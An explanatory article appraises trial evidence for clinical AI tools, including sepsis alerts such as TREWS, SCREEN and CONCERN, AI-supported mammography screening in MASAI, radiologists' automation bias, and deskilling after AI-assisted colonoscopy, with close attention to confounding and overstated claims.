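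The main study of its effects, by Adams and colleagues (2022), monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response, although the commentary on the Epic model calls the study a trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of nine studies of AI aids in use, classifies the study as a non-randomised cohort study.

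The distinction matters because staff may respond quickly more often when patients would do better anyway. In the made-up example below, 1,000 patients trigger an alert, half of them on calm shifts and half on overloaded ones. Mortality is 12% on calm shifts and 20% on overloaded shifts, and a quick confirmation does not affect survival. But staff quickly confirm 80% of alerts on calm shifts and only 40% on overloaded ones.

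| | Calm shifts | Overloaded shifts | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed within three hours | 48 deaths among 400 | 40 deaths among 200 | 88 deaths among 600 (14.7%) |
| Alert not confirmed in time | 12 deaths among 100 | 60 deaths among 300 | 72 deaths among 400 (18.0%) |

Patients with a quick confirmation appear to have 18.5% lower mortality, almost exactly the difference in the TREWS study, although the confirmation saved nobody. The TREWS researchers, who included the causal inference specialist Roy Adams, knew about this problem, called confounding, and adjusted for as many differences between the patients as they could. But adjustment can only remove the effect of things that someone has measured, and how busy a nurse was at the time is hard to reconstruct from a patient's record.

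Confounding could also make the study underestimate the benefit of a quick response. Clinicians may respond fastest to the patients who look most ill, and these patients are more likely to die even when treated quickly. Which bias is larger depends on the hospital.

Even a perfect adjustment for differences between the groups wouldn't show the effect of having TREWS, because it was running for both. The study compared fast and slow responses to alerts, but a hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS needs to know how its patients would do without alerts. Some patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly would have received antibiotics just as soon from a doctor who noticed the sepsis unaided. TREWS may well save lives, plausibly by speeding up treatment, but this study can't show how many.

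### SCREEN, with alerts visible or hidden

A better comparison needs wards where the software runs but staff can't see its alerts. The SCREEN trial included such wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's stepped-wedge design. All 45 wards began with hidden alerts. Every two months, five more wards switched to visible alerts, in random order, until all had them.

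The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. It used no machine learning. Nurses and doctors on the wards with visible alerts also had a set procedure for assessing the patient, with suggested tests and treatment.

Critical Care Reviews, which summarises trials for intensive-care doctors, gives results for 60,055 patients. The last column of the table adjusts for differences between wards and for changes over time.

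| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 12% lower odds |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| "Code blue" emergency call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
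| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

Nearly the same share of patients died with and without visible alerts (a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points), but the adjusted risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The raw and adjusted results can differ because a stepped-wedge trial has more patients with visible alerts in its later months, and COVID-19 arrived during this trial. On admission, 11.8% of the patients in the visible group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. More of them also had weakened immune systems. The adjusted result implies that about 3.7% of the patients in the visible group would have died if the alerts had stayed hidden.

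The 3.7% is the researchers' estimate, not a directly observed rate. It relies on the fact that for most of the trial, some wards had visible alerts while others did not. Randomizing the order in which wards got visible alerts makes the estimate far better than a plain before-and-after comparison. But the pandemic hit some wards harder than others, and the researchers had to leave out data from wards that became intensive-care units. With so few deaths overall, a modest error in the adjustment for time could create or hide an effect of this size.

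Judging by the changes in treatment, the true benefit was probably smaller than 15%. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. The share given new antibiotics rose from 72.2% to 80.8%. If the alerts caused both differences, about 330 more patients got early fluids and 370 more got antibiotics, and many of them were probably the same people. The researchers estimated that one death was avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths in total. Saving one life for every two or three patients whose treatment changed would be an extraordinary success rate, though staff may also have helped patients in ways these figures don't capture, such as by checking on them more often.

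The apparent harms are uncertain too. The alerts could have increased *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, by leading to unnecessary antibiotics. But patients in the two groups had almost the same number of days without antibiotics, and drug-resistant bacteria became less common. The increase in kidney treatment is harder to dismiss because it was large and had strong statistical evidence. A hospital that introduces such an alert should at least track these outcomes as well as deaths.

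### CONCERN and the nurse's suspicion

Nurses sometimes sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs make it obvious. They may notice that the patient looks paler, or that blood pressure takes longer to recover after they turn the patient in bed. They then check on the patient more often and record more than hospital policy requires. Doctors can see each entry in the record, but they may not notice the pattern.

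The CONCERN early warning system turns this pattern into a risk score. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model considers how often and when nurses assess a patient. It updates the score every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the list of patients that doctors and nurses see when they log in. The alert is passive, and staff can open the icon to see what the score is based on. The hospitals in the trial did not change their rules for responding to a deteriorating patient.

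Critics faulted the first Epic model because its score depended partly on clinicians' suspicions. CONCERN uses such suspicions deliberately. A doctor gains little from an alert based on the doctor's own antibiotic order, but may gain a lot from learning that the nurse is worried.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show the icon or not. The trial lasted a year at each of two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with CONCERN and 265 among 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely, and sepsis was 7.5% less likely. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. These figures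 come from the preprint. The trial was later published in *Nature Medicine*, and a correction followed.

The mean hospital stay also fell by 8.6%, from 172.7 to 157.9 hours. The preprint's abstract gives the reduction as 11.2%, but that doesn't match its adjusted ratio of 0.914, which also corresponds to 8.6%.

A one-third reduction in deaths would be remarkable for a coloured icon that nobody has to open. The increase in transfers to intensive care could plausibly explain it, because doctors may have moved patients while there was still time to help them. But the size of the effect is hard to judge because of how the researchers counted deaths.

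The researchers followed each patient only until the first bad event, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it could have moved some deaths out of the count without preventing them. The adjusted results correspond to about 100 extra transfers and about 100 fewer deaths. Most patients who go to intensive care survive, so uncounted deaths after transfer probably explain only part of the reduction. Counting all deaths in each group, including those after another bad event, would be a better test.

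The trial also excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any of the events it counted. If a red icon led some doctors to discuss such an order earlier with a dying patient, that patient would have been excluded from the CONCERN group, while a similar patient on a unit without CONCERN would have counted as a death. The trial's design made this possible, though nothing in the preprint suggests it happened often.

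The two groups were also somewhat uneven. By chance, 12 of the units without CONCERN were intensive-care units, compared with 9 of those with it, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, which may be why the adjusted reduction is smaller than the raw 42%. The trial is still much stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison, because random assignment meant that how busy or skilled the staff were had no influence on which units got the icon.

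Long use could weaken CONCERN in a way that wouldn't affect a model based on blood tests. If nurses are reassured by a green icon and check those patients less often, the patients' records will contain fewer signs of worry and the icon will stay green. A hospital that requires more frequent routine notes could also unintentionally change what the pattern of notes indicates. A one-year trial may be too short for either problem to appear.

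### A risk display in a cardiology ward

A trial at the University of Virginia tested another display, called CoMET, and found no benefit. CoMET combines vital signs and laboratory results with data from continuous heart and breathing monitors, and screens on the ward show how each patient's estimated risk is changing. The trial took place on an 85-bed cardiology floor. The protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial*, describes how researchers assigned rooms to have the display or not. For patients in display rooms, staff also mentioned the score on ward rounds. The main outcome was the number of hours without a serious deterioration. MedPath, which copies entries from trial registries, lists 10,424 participants.

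Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) report in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* that the display did not improve patients' outcomes. But clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and they tended to move sicker patients into those beds. The analysis stopped counting these patients once they were moved.

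The transfers probably made the display look less effective than it was, because moving declining patients from ordinary rooms to display beds left healthier patients, on average, in the ordinary rooms. Keim-Malpass and colleagues acknowledge that the transfers undermined the randomisation. The result is therefore weak evidence against the display, but it gives hospitals no reason to expect a benefit.

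The result is more likely because clinicians learned little new from the display than because they lacked interest in it, since they apparently wanted it used for their sickest patients. Staff on a cardiology floor already watch heart monitors, and much of the CoMET score comes from the same signals. CONCERN, by contrast, shows doctors a pattern they would otherwise rarely see. The two trials differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation, but it is what we would expect from error overlap.

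### Who receives the alert

A correct alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* summarises a 2013 trial by Bailey and colleagues that tested an early warning score on 19,116 general-ward patients in one US hospital. Patients flagged by the score were much more likely to die or need intensive care. The hospital sent the alerts to the nurse manager in real time for one group and withheld them for the other, but flagged patients in both groups died or moved to intensive care at the same rates.

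The nurse manager could not treat the patients and had to persuade someone else to come. Two other systems had more staff handling alerts. At the US health provider Kaiser Permanente, a model scored patients every hour in 19 hospitals, and a team of remote nurses reviewed the scores. Taj and colleagues report that patients who triggered an alert had a 16% lower risk of dying within 30 days than similar patients in hospitals that had not yet introduced the system, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hospitals did not adopt the system at random, so part of the difference may have other causes.

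The remote nurses also protect ward staff from false alerts. If only one alert in five is right, the remote nurses, whose whole job is to check alerts, can dismiss the other four before they interrupt anyone on the ward. The remote nurses could still develop alert fatigue, but a hospital can measure how well they perform because every alert passes through a small group of people.

The second system, in a United States emergency department, displayed a sepsis warning in the patient's record and automatically notified a pharmacist. Tarabichi and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with 598 patients. Patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. Those with the warning also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those without it. The pharmacist is a good recipient because the alert calls for preparing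 antibiotics, a specific task that is already part of the job.

These results suggest that the response matters at least as much as the model, and Taj and colleagues reach a similar view. SCREEN also supports it, if its benefit is real, because it paired a rule using three vital signs with a clear procedure for what to do next. CONCERN is the main exception, since it changed only what staff could see. But a system's success with a good response team doesn't show that the model is unimportant. At Kaiser, for example, the remote nurses could review only the patients the model flagged.

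Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, combined randomised trials of fixed rules, predictive models and continuous monitoring. None clearly reduced deaths compared with standard care. For predictive models, the estimated odds of death were 22% higher, but the plausible range ran from 39% lower to 131% higher, which is too wide to show whether they help or harm. The main analysis of deaths used only 13,716 observations, so it can't have included SCREEN or CONCERN, each with about 60,000. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in every comparison as very low and advised hospitals not to choose a system by the type of algorithm alone.

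To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the response, researchers would have to change one and hold the other constant. The four health systems that moved from version 1 of the Epic model to version 2 came close, because they replaced a weak model with a better one and left the rest of their procedures alone. But Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether fewer patients died. Researchers could instead keep the same model and randomly assign wards to send its alerts either to the patient's own nurse or to a team that can start treatment at once.

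## AI as a reader of screening mammograms

Hospital alarms have to reach someone within hours, but breast screening is less urgent because most of the women invited feel well. Many programmes use the extra time to have two radiologists read every set of breast X-rays (mammograms). Reading them is difficult because cancer is rare, with screening in southern Sweden finding about five cancers per 1,000 women.

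### Double reading and interval cancers

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists assess each examination, a practice called double reading. Either can send a difficult examination to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading therefore takes about 2,300 extra readings to find each extra cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

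When a radiologist misses a cancer, the woman gets a normal result, and a doctor may diagnose the cancer only months later, after she notices a lump. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening, which in Sweden comes one and a half to two years later. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and programmes count them to judge how well screening works.

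However, many interval cancers don't result from reading errors. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed 17%, while 41% showed no sign of cancer even in hindsight and the rest showed only minimal signs. A British study, *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, estimated that 12.9% of interval cancers had been missed, and Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% had looked highly suspicious on the screening images. The estimates vary, but they all suggest that even a perfect reader would leave most interval cancers undetected.

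### One radiologist or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The commercial AI system, Transpara, was trained on more than 200,000 examinations to recognise suspicious areas. Some of these examinations were earlier images of cancers that radiologists had overlooked.

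Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Only 7.2% of women had a score of 10, so the rest had one reader instead of two. Radiologists still made every decision.

The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished a first look. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

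Transpara can prompt a radiologist to look again at a suspicious area, but if it gives a woman a low score, her mammogram isn't read by a second radiologist who might have caught the first one's mistake. The results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group show why the researchers accepted this risk. The table leaves out 306 of these women, who had no score.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women for each cancer |
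|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and write that they meant "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to be more suspicious of a faint shadow in a high-risk examination and less inclined to recall a woman for the same shadow in a low-risk one.

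The threshold formula for a single alert supports this. In the formula, U is the harm of a needless recall divided by the harm of a missed cancer. When one in 14 women has cancer, the evidence for cancer has to be 13 times U before a recall is worthwhile. When one in 5,077 has cancer, it has to be about 5,100 times U, roughly 400 times stronger. The right adjustment is smaller in practice, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image and their evidence overlaps. But any such adjustment makes a radiologist less likely to find a cancer that the AI has scored low.

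### More cancers found with less reading

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on the cancers that appeared after a normal result.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
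| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings. The group's 83 additional recalls led to 76 more cancer diagnoses and only seven more false positives, an unusually high proportion of cancers for a screening test. The researchers didn't measure the time saved, but at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours.

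### Why the "12% reduction" is not established

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases".

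MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less work for radiologists. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20 for AI-supported reading to pass, and it narrowly did. To establish a reduction, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1.00. The July 2026 position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant.

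The trial was too small to confirm a difference of this size. It would have needed more than a million women, about eleven times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

A reduction in interval cancers is still plausible. In the review of 46 interval cancers, an AI model had marked the correct location on the earlier screening images in 35% of cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's system identified 25% of interval cancers in past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). If radiologists acted on half of such findings, interval cancers would fall by 12% to 18%.

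The claim that AI support led to fewer aggressive interval cancers is also uncertain. The largest difference was in subtypes with a worse outlook, with 43 cases in the AI group and 59 in the group without AI, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive.

### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis

The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but sensitivity can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. The trial calculated it as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. With 93 interval cancers, the same number as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78.4%, because radiologists found more cancers at screening. Under this definition, finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a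 dangerous one.

Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of tumours. But during screening and follow-up, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Many of the 65 additional cancers may be ones that double reading would find at a later screening. Others might never have caused symptoms. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it may lead to surgery or other treatment that the woman didn't need.

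The 76 additional cancers found at screening ranged from types that usually grow slowly to aggressive ones. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase, and that about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly. The AI group also had ten more triple-negative cancers (16 against 6), an aggressive type that doctors would want to find early.

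The European position paper interprets the additional cancers as a benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is probably right for many of them, but the next screening round would be a better test. If the AI found cancers early, radiologists should find correspondingly fewer in the same women next time, but if it mostly found harmless ones, the number will fall little or not at all. Sánchez points out that the three main MASAI reports did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as endpoints. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (2025) also finds no direct evidence that AI in screening improves survival.

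The AI tested in MASAI still did better than earlier software for marking mammograms. Lång and colleagues cite a study of that software in which radiologists using it found 34% more in situ cancers, a difference that could have been due to chance, and did not find a greater number of invasive cancers. The older tools also increased false positives.

### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

A laboratory experiment gives a much worse impression of how radiologists work with AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and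 wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These are the same kind of commission errors that Skitka's students made in the flight simulator. The figures don't measure the harm precisely, because they compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice.

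A 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues did include unaided reading, and used a real commercial AI system. Ten readers assessed 60 examinations without the AI and again with it six weeks later. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without it to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently. Such omission errors are the greater worry for MASAI's workflow, where examinations with a low score also get no second reader.

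False prompts were less harmful. On normal examinations that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The AI displayed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area they would otherwise have found suspicious. But readers took 34 seconds on examinations with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none.

### How both results can hold

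The most obvious explanation is that the AI in the experiments was wrong far more often. In the Dratsch experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate on those cases, which lowered their overall accuracy by about 18 points. If 2% of suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, their overall accuracy would have fallen by about one point.

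Similar arithmetic applies to missed cancers. If an AI flags 90% of the cancers in a screening programme, a 32-point fall in radiologists' sensitivity on the other 10% lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. Radiologists make up for this if their sensitivity on the flagged cancers rises by 3.6 points. In Chen's test set, the AI had missed a much larger share of the cancers, 14 of 40, so readers would have needed a gain of about 17 points on the other 26 to break even.

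False flags were common in MASAI too, so they need a different explanation. Among the first 490 examinations that Transpara put in its highest-risk group, radiologists found cancer in 136, so at least seven in ten of these flags were apparently false. Radiologists rejected most of them. Over the whole trial they recalled only 38.9% of the women in this group, although their instructions favoured recall.

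MASAI's radiologists may have found false flags easier to reject because a mark on an image directs attention to one place, which a radiologist can inspect in a few seconds, whereas checking a suggested BI-RADS category takes much the same reasoning as choosing one. They also saw false flags regularly in their daily work, while the experiment's participants had good reason to trust the eleventh suggestion because the first ten were correct.

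The timing of the AI's output also differed. In MASAI, radiologists formed a first impression before they saw the AI's marks, although they already knew its risk score. In the experiment, they could see the AI's suggested category when they chose their own.

Showing the AI's findings even later might protect better against automation bias, but it may also reduce the benefit. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women, radiologists saw the AI's findings only at the consensus meeting. That study and a smaller Hungarian one found only 4% to 5% more cancers when AI supplemented a single reader. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come partly from giving radiologists the information while they read, although the studies also used different software.

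The case mix also matters. Two-thirds of the examinations in Chen's study showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening. A reader who expects to find cancer in most images may search them differently and may also interpret the absence of an AI flag differently.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues counted a rating as wrong if it was not the correct BI-RADS category, even if the radiologist would still have recalled the woman. MASAI counted cancers and recalls after any second reading and consensus meeting, which gave colleagues a chance to correct mistakes. It also measured only the net effect, so radiologists could have missed some cancers because of a low AI score while finding a larger number because of a high one.

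Consistent with this possibility, radiologists in MASAI found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI support than without it (31 against 40), although they found more cancers overall. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and a Spanish study also found fewer of them with AI. But the numbers are small enough that chance could explain them, and Hernström and colleagues cite other research that doesn't support the idea that AI gives lobular cancers low scores.

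### Other programmes and longer use

MASAI tested one AI product with one make of mammography machine. Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, read all the images at a single unit in Malmö, in a programme that recalls only about 2% of women. Evidence from other countries is therefore valuable, even where it is less rigorous.

PRAIM, a German evaluation of 463,094 women, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with almost the same recall rate. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. If the AI in these programmes had given wrong advice as often as in the experiments, and radiologists had followed it as often, we would expect fewer cancers found or more false positives.

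But neither programme assigned women at random. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined five non-randomised studies and found a 22% increase in detection. Their estimate from three randomised or paired trials, including MASAI, was 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. They warn that confounding could explain the larger gain in the non-randomised studies.

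They also found that the accuracy of AI working alone varied widely between studies, with an average specificity of 92.4%. At that level, AI would wrongly flag 7.6% of healthy women, about five times the share that radiologists in MASAI wrongly recalled. This variation is especially a problem for triage, because the AI's score determines which mammograms get a second reader. When Google's system ran in the background at 12 NHS sites, its scores were distributed differently from those in the earlier data, and the researchers concluded that the threshold needed recalibrating. A programme that copied MASAI's threshold without checking it locally could send too few mammograms to a second reader.

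Radiologists' behaviour may also change as they get used to the AI. After about 80,000 women had been screened, radiologists in the MASAI trial had found 20% more cancers with AI support than without it, and by the end they had found 29% more. Subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones gives 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 women, or about 57% more. Chance could explain the increase, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and come to trust it more as they saw its flags confirmed.

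More trust could also make radiologists less careful with low-scoring examinations. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could lead to over-reliance, and a trial with 20 months of screening may be too short to detect it. A programme could test for this each year by giving its radiologists past examinations that contain cancers but received low AI scores, and counting how many of the cancers they still find.

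## Polyp detection in colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The endoscopist has to notice growths on the lining, called polyps, while the camera is passing them, whereas a radiologist can return to a mammogram. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over several years. The endoscopist can usually remove them during the procedure. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and they miss tiny and flat ones more often.

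### A box on live video

Detection software uses a neural network trained on colonoscopy images and video in which people have marked the polyps. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then looks more closely and decides whether to remove it. The software can't find a polyp that the camera doesn't show, such as one behind a fold that the endoscopist never opens up.

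In an ordinary examination nobody knows how many adenomas the endoscopist missed, so a hospital can't calculate sensitivity. Instead, it tracks the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. But a patient with one 3-millimetre adenoma counts the same in this rate as a patient with five large ones.

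Henry and East (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the adenoma detection rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly the endoscopist searches the bowel. If so, software that points out tiny adenomas already in view could raise the rate but prevent few additional cancers.

### More adenomas, mostly small ones

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports pooled results from 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. The figures for advanced growths (cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer) come from 22 of those trials.

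| | With software | Without it | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.7% | 36.7% | 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.98 | 0.78 | – |
| Patients with an advanced growth found | 12.7% | 11.5% | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) |

In 100 examinations, the software thus helps endoscopists find adenomas in eight more patients, and an advanced growth in about one more.

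Researchers can measure missed adenomas by examining the same patient twice. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* concludes from such trials that endoscopists miss fewer adenomas with the software, particularly tiny ones. *Impact of an artificial intelligence-aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, a trial with trainees by Yamaguchi, Shimoda and colleagues, found fewer misses but no increase in the detection rate. That rate is the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, so finding a patient's second adenoma can reduce misses without raising it.

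The software seems to add less where endoscopists already find many adenomas. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports a trial of 1,373 people in which endoscopists found adenomas in 54.7% of patients with the software and 53.9% without it. They found sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous, in 9.0% of patients with the software and 6.0% without it. In a three-month trial in routine practice at Stanford University, endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it.

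### Whether the extra findings help patients

Endoscopists also remove more harmless polyps when they use the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports an increase of 11% to 39%. Each removal carries a small risk and creates work for a pathologist. Guidelines set the date of the next colonoscopy partly by the number of polyps removed, so finding more tiny adenomas leads to more repeat examinations. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

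Guideline panels have responded differently to this evidence. The American Gastroenterological Association's panel used the 44-trial analysis and made no recommendation for or against the software, because it was very uncertain about the effect on cancer and deaths. In 2025, a panel for the medical journal *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use. More detection trials would not easily settle the dispute, because it depends on how many of the additional small adenomas found with the software would have become cancers. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* suggests that ACCEPT, a large international study, could help answer this.

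### The fall in unaided detection in Poland

Four Polish centres taking part in ACCEPT introduced detection software in November and December 2021, after which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

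Before the software was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the software, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). That corresponds to a fall from 28.4% to about 21.5%.

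The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. Any additional adenomas they missed were therefore probably mostly less dangerous ones, although the study was too small to rule out a change in the detection of advanced adenomas or cancers.

The table shows the rates at each centre. The later figures come from subtracting the earlier counts from the published totals.

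| Centre | Before | After, without software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) |

Detection fell at all four centres, but much of the overall fall comes from Centre 3. At the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

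### Did the software cause the fall?

The study was not randomized, and patients in the earlier and later periods differed. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age only by whether a patient was at least 60, although age was the strongest predictor they found. They could only partly adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was missing from the records in 35% of cases in the earlier period and 40% in the later one.

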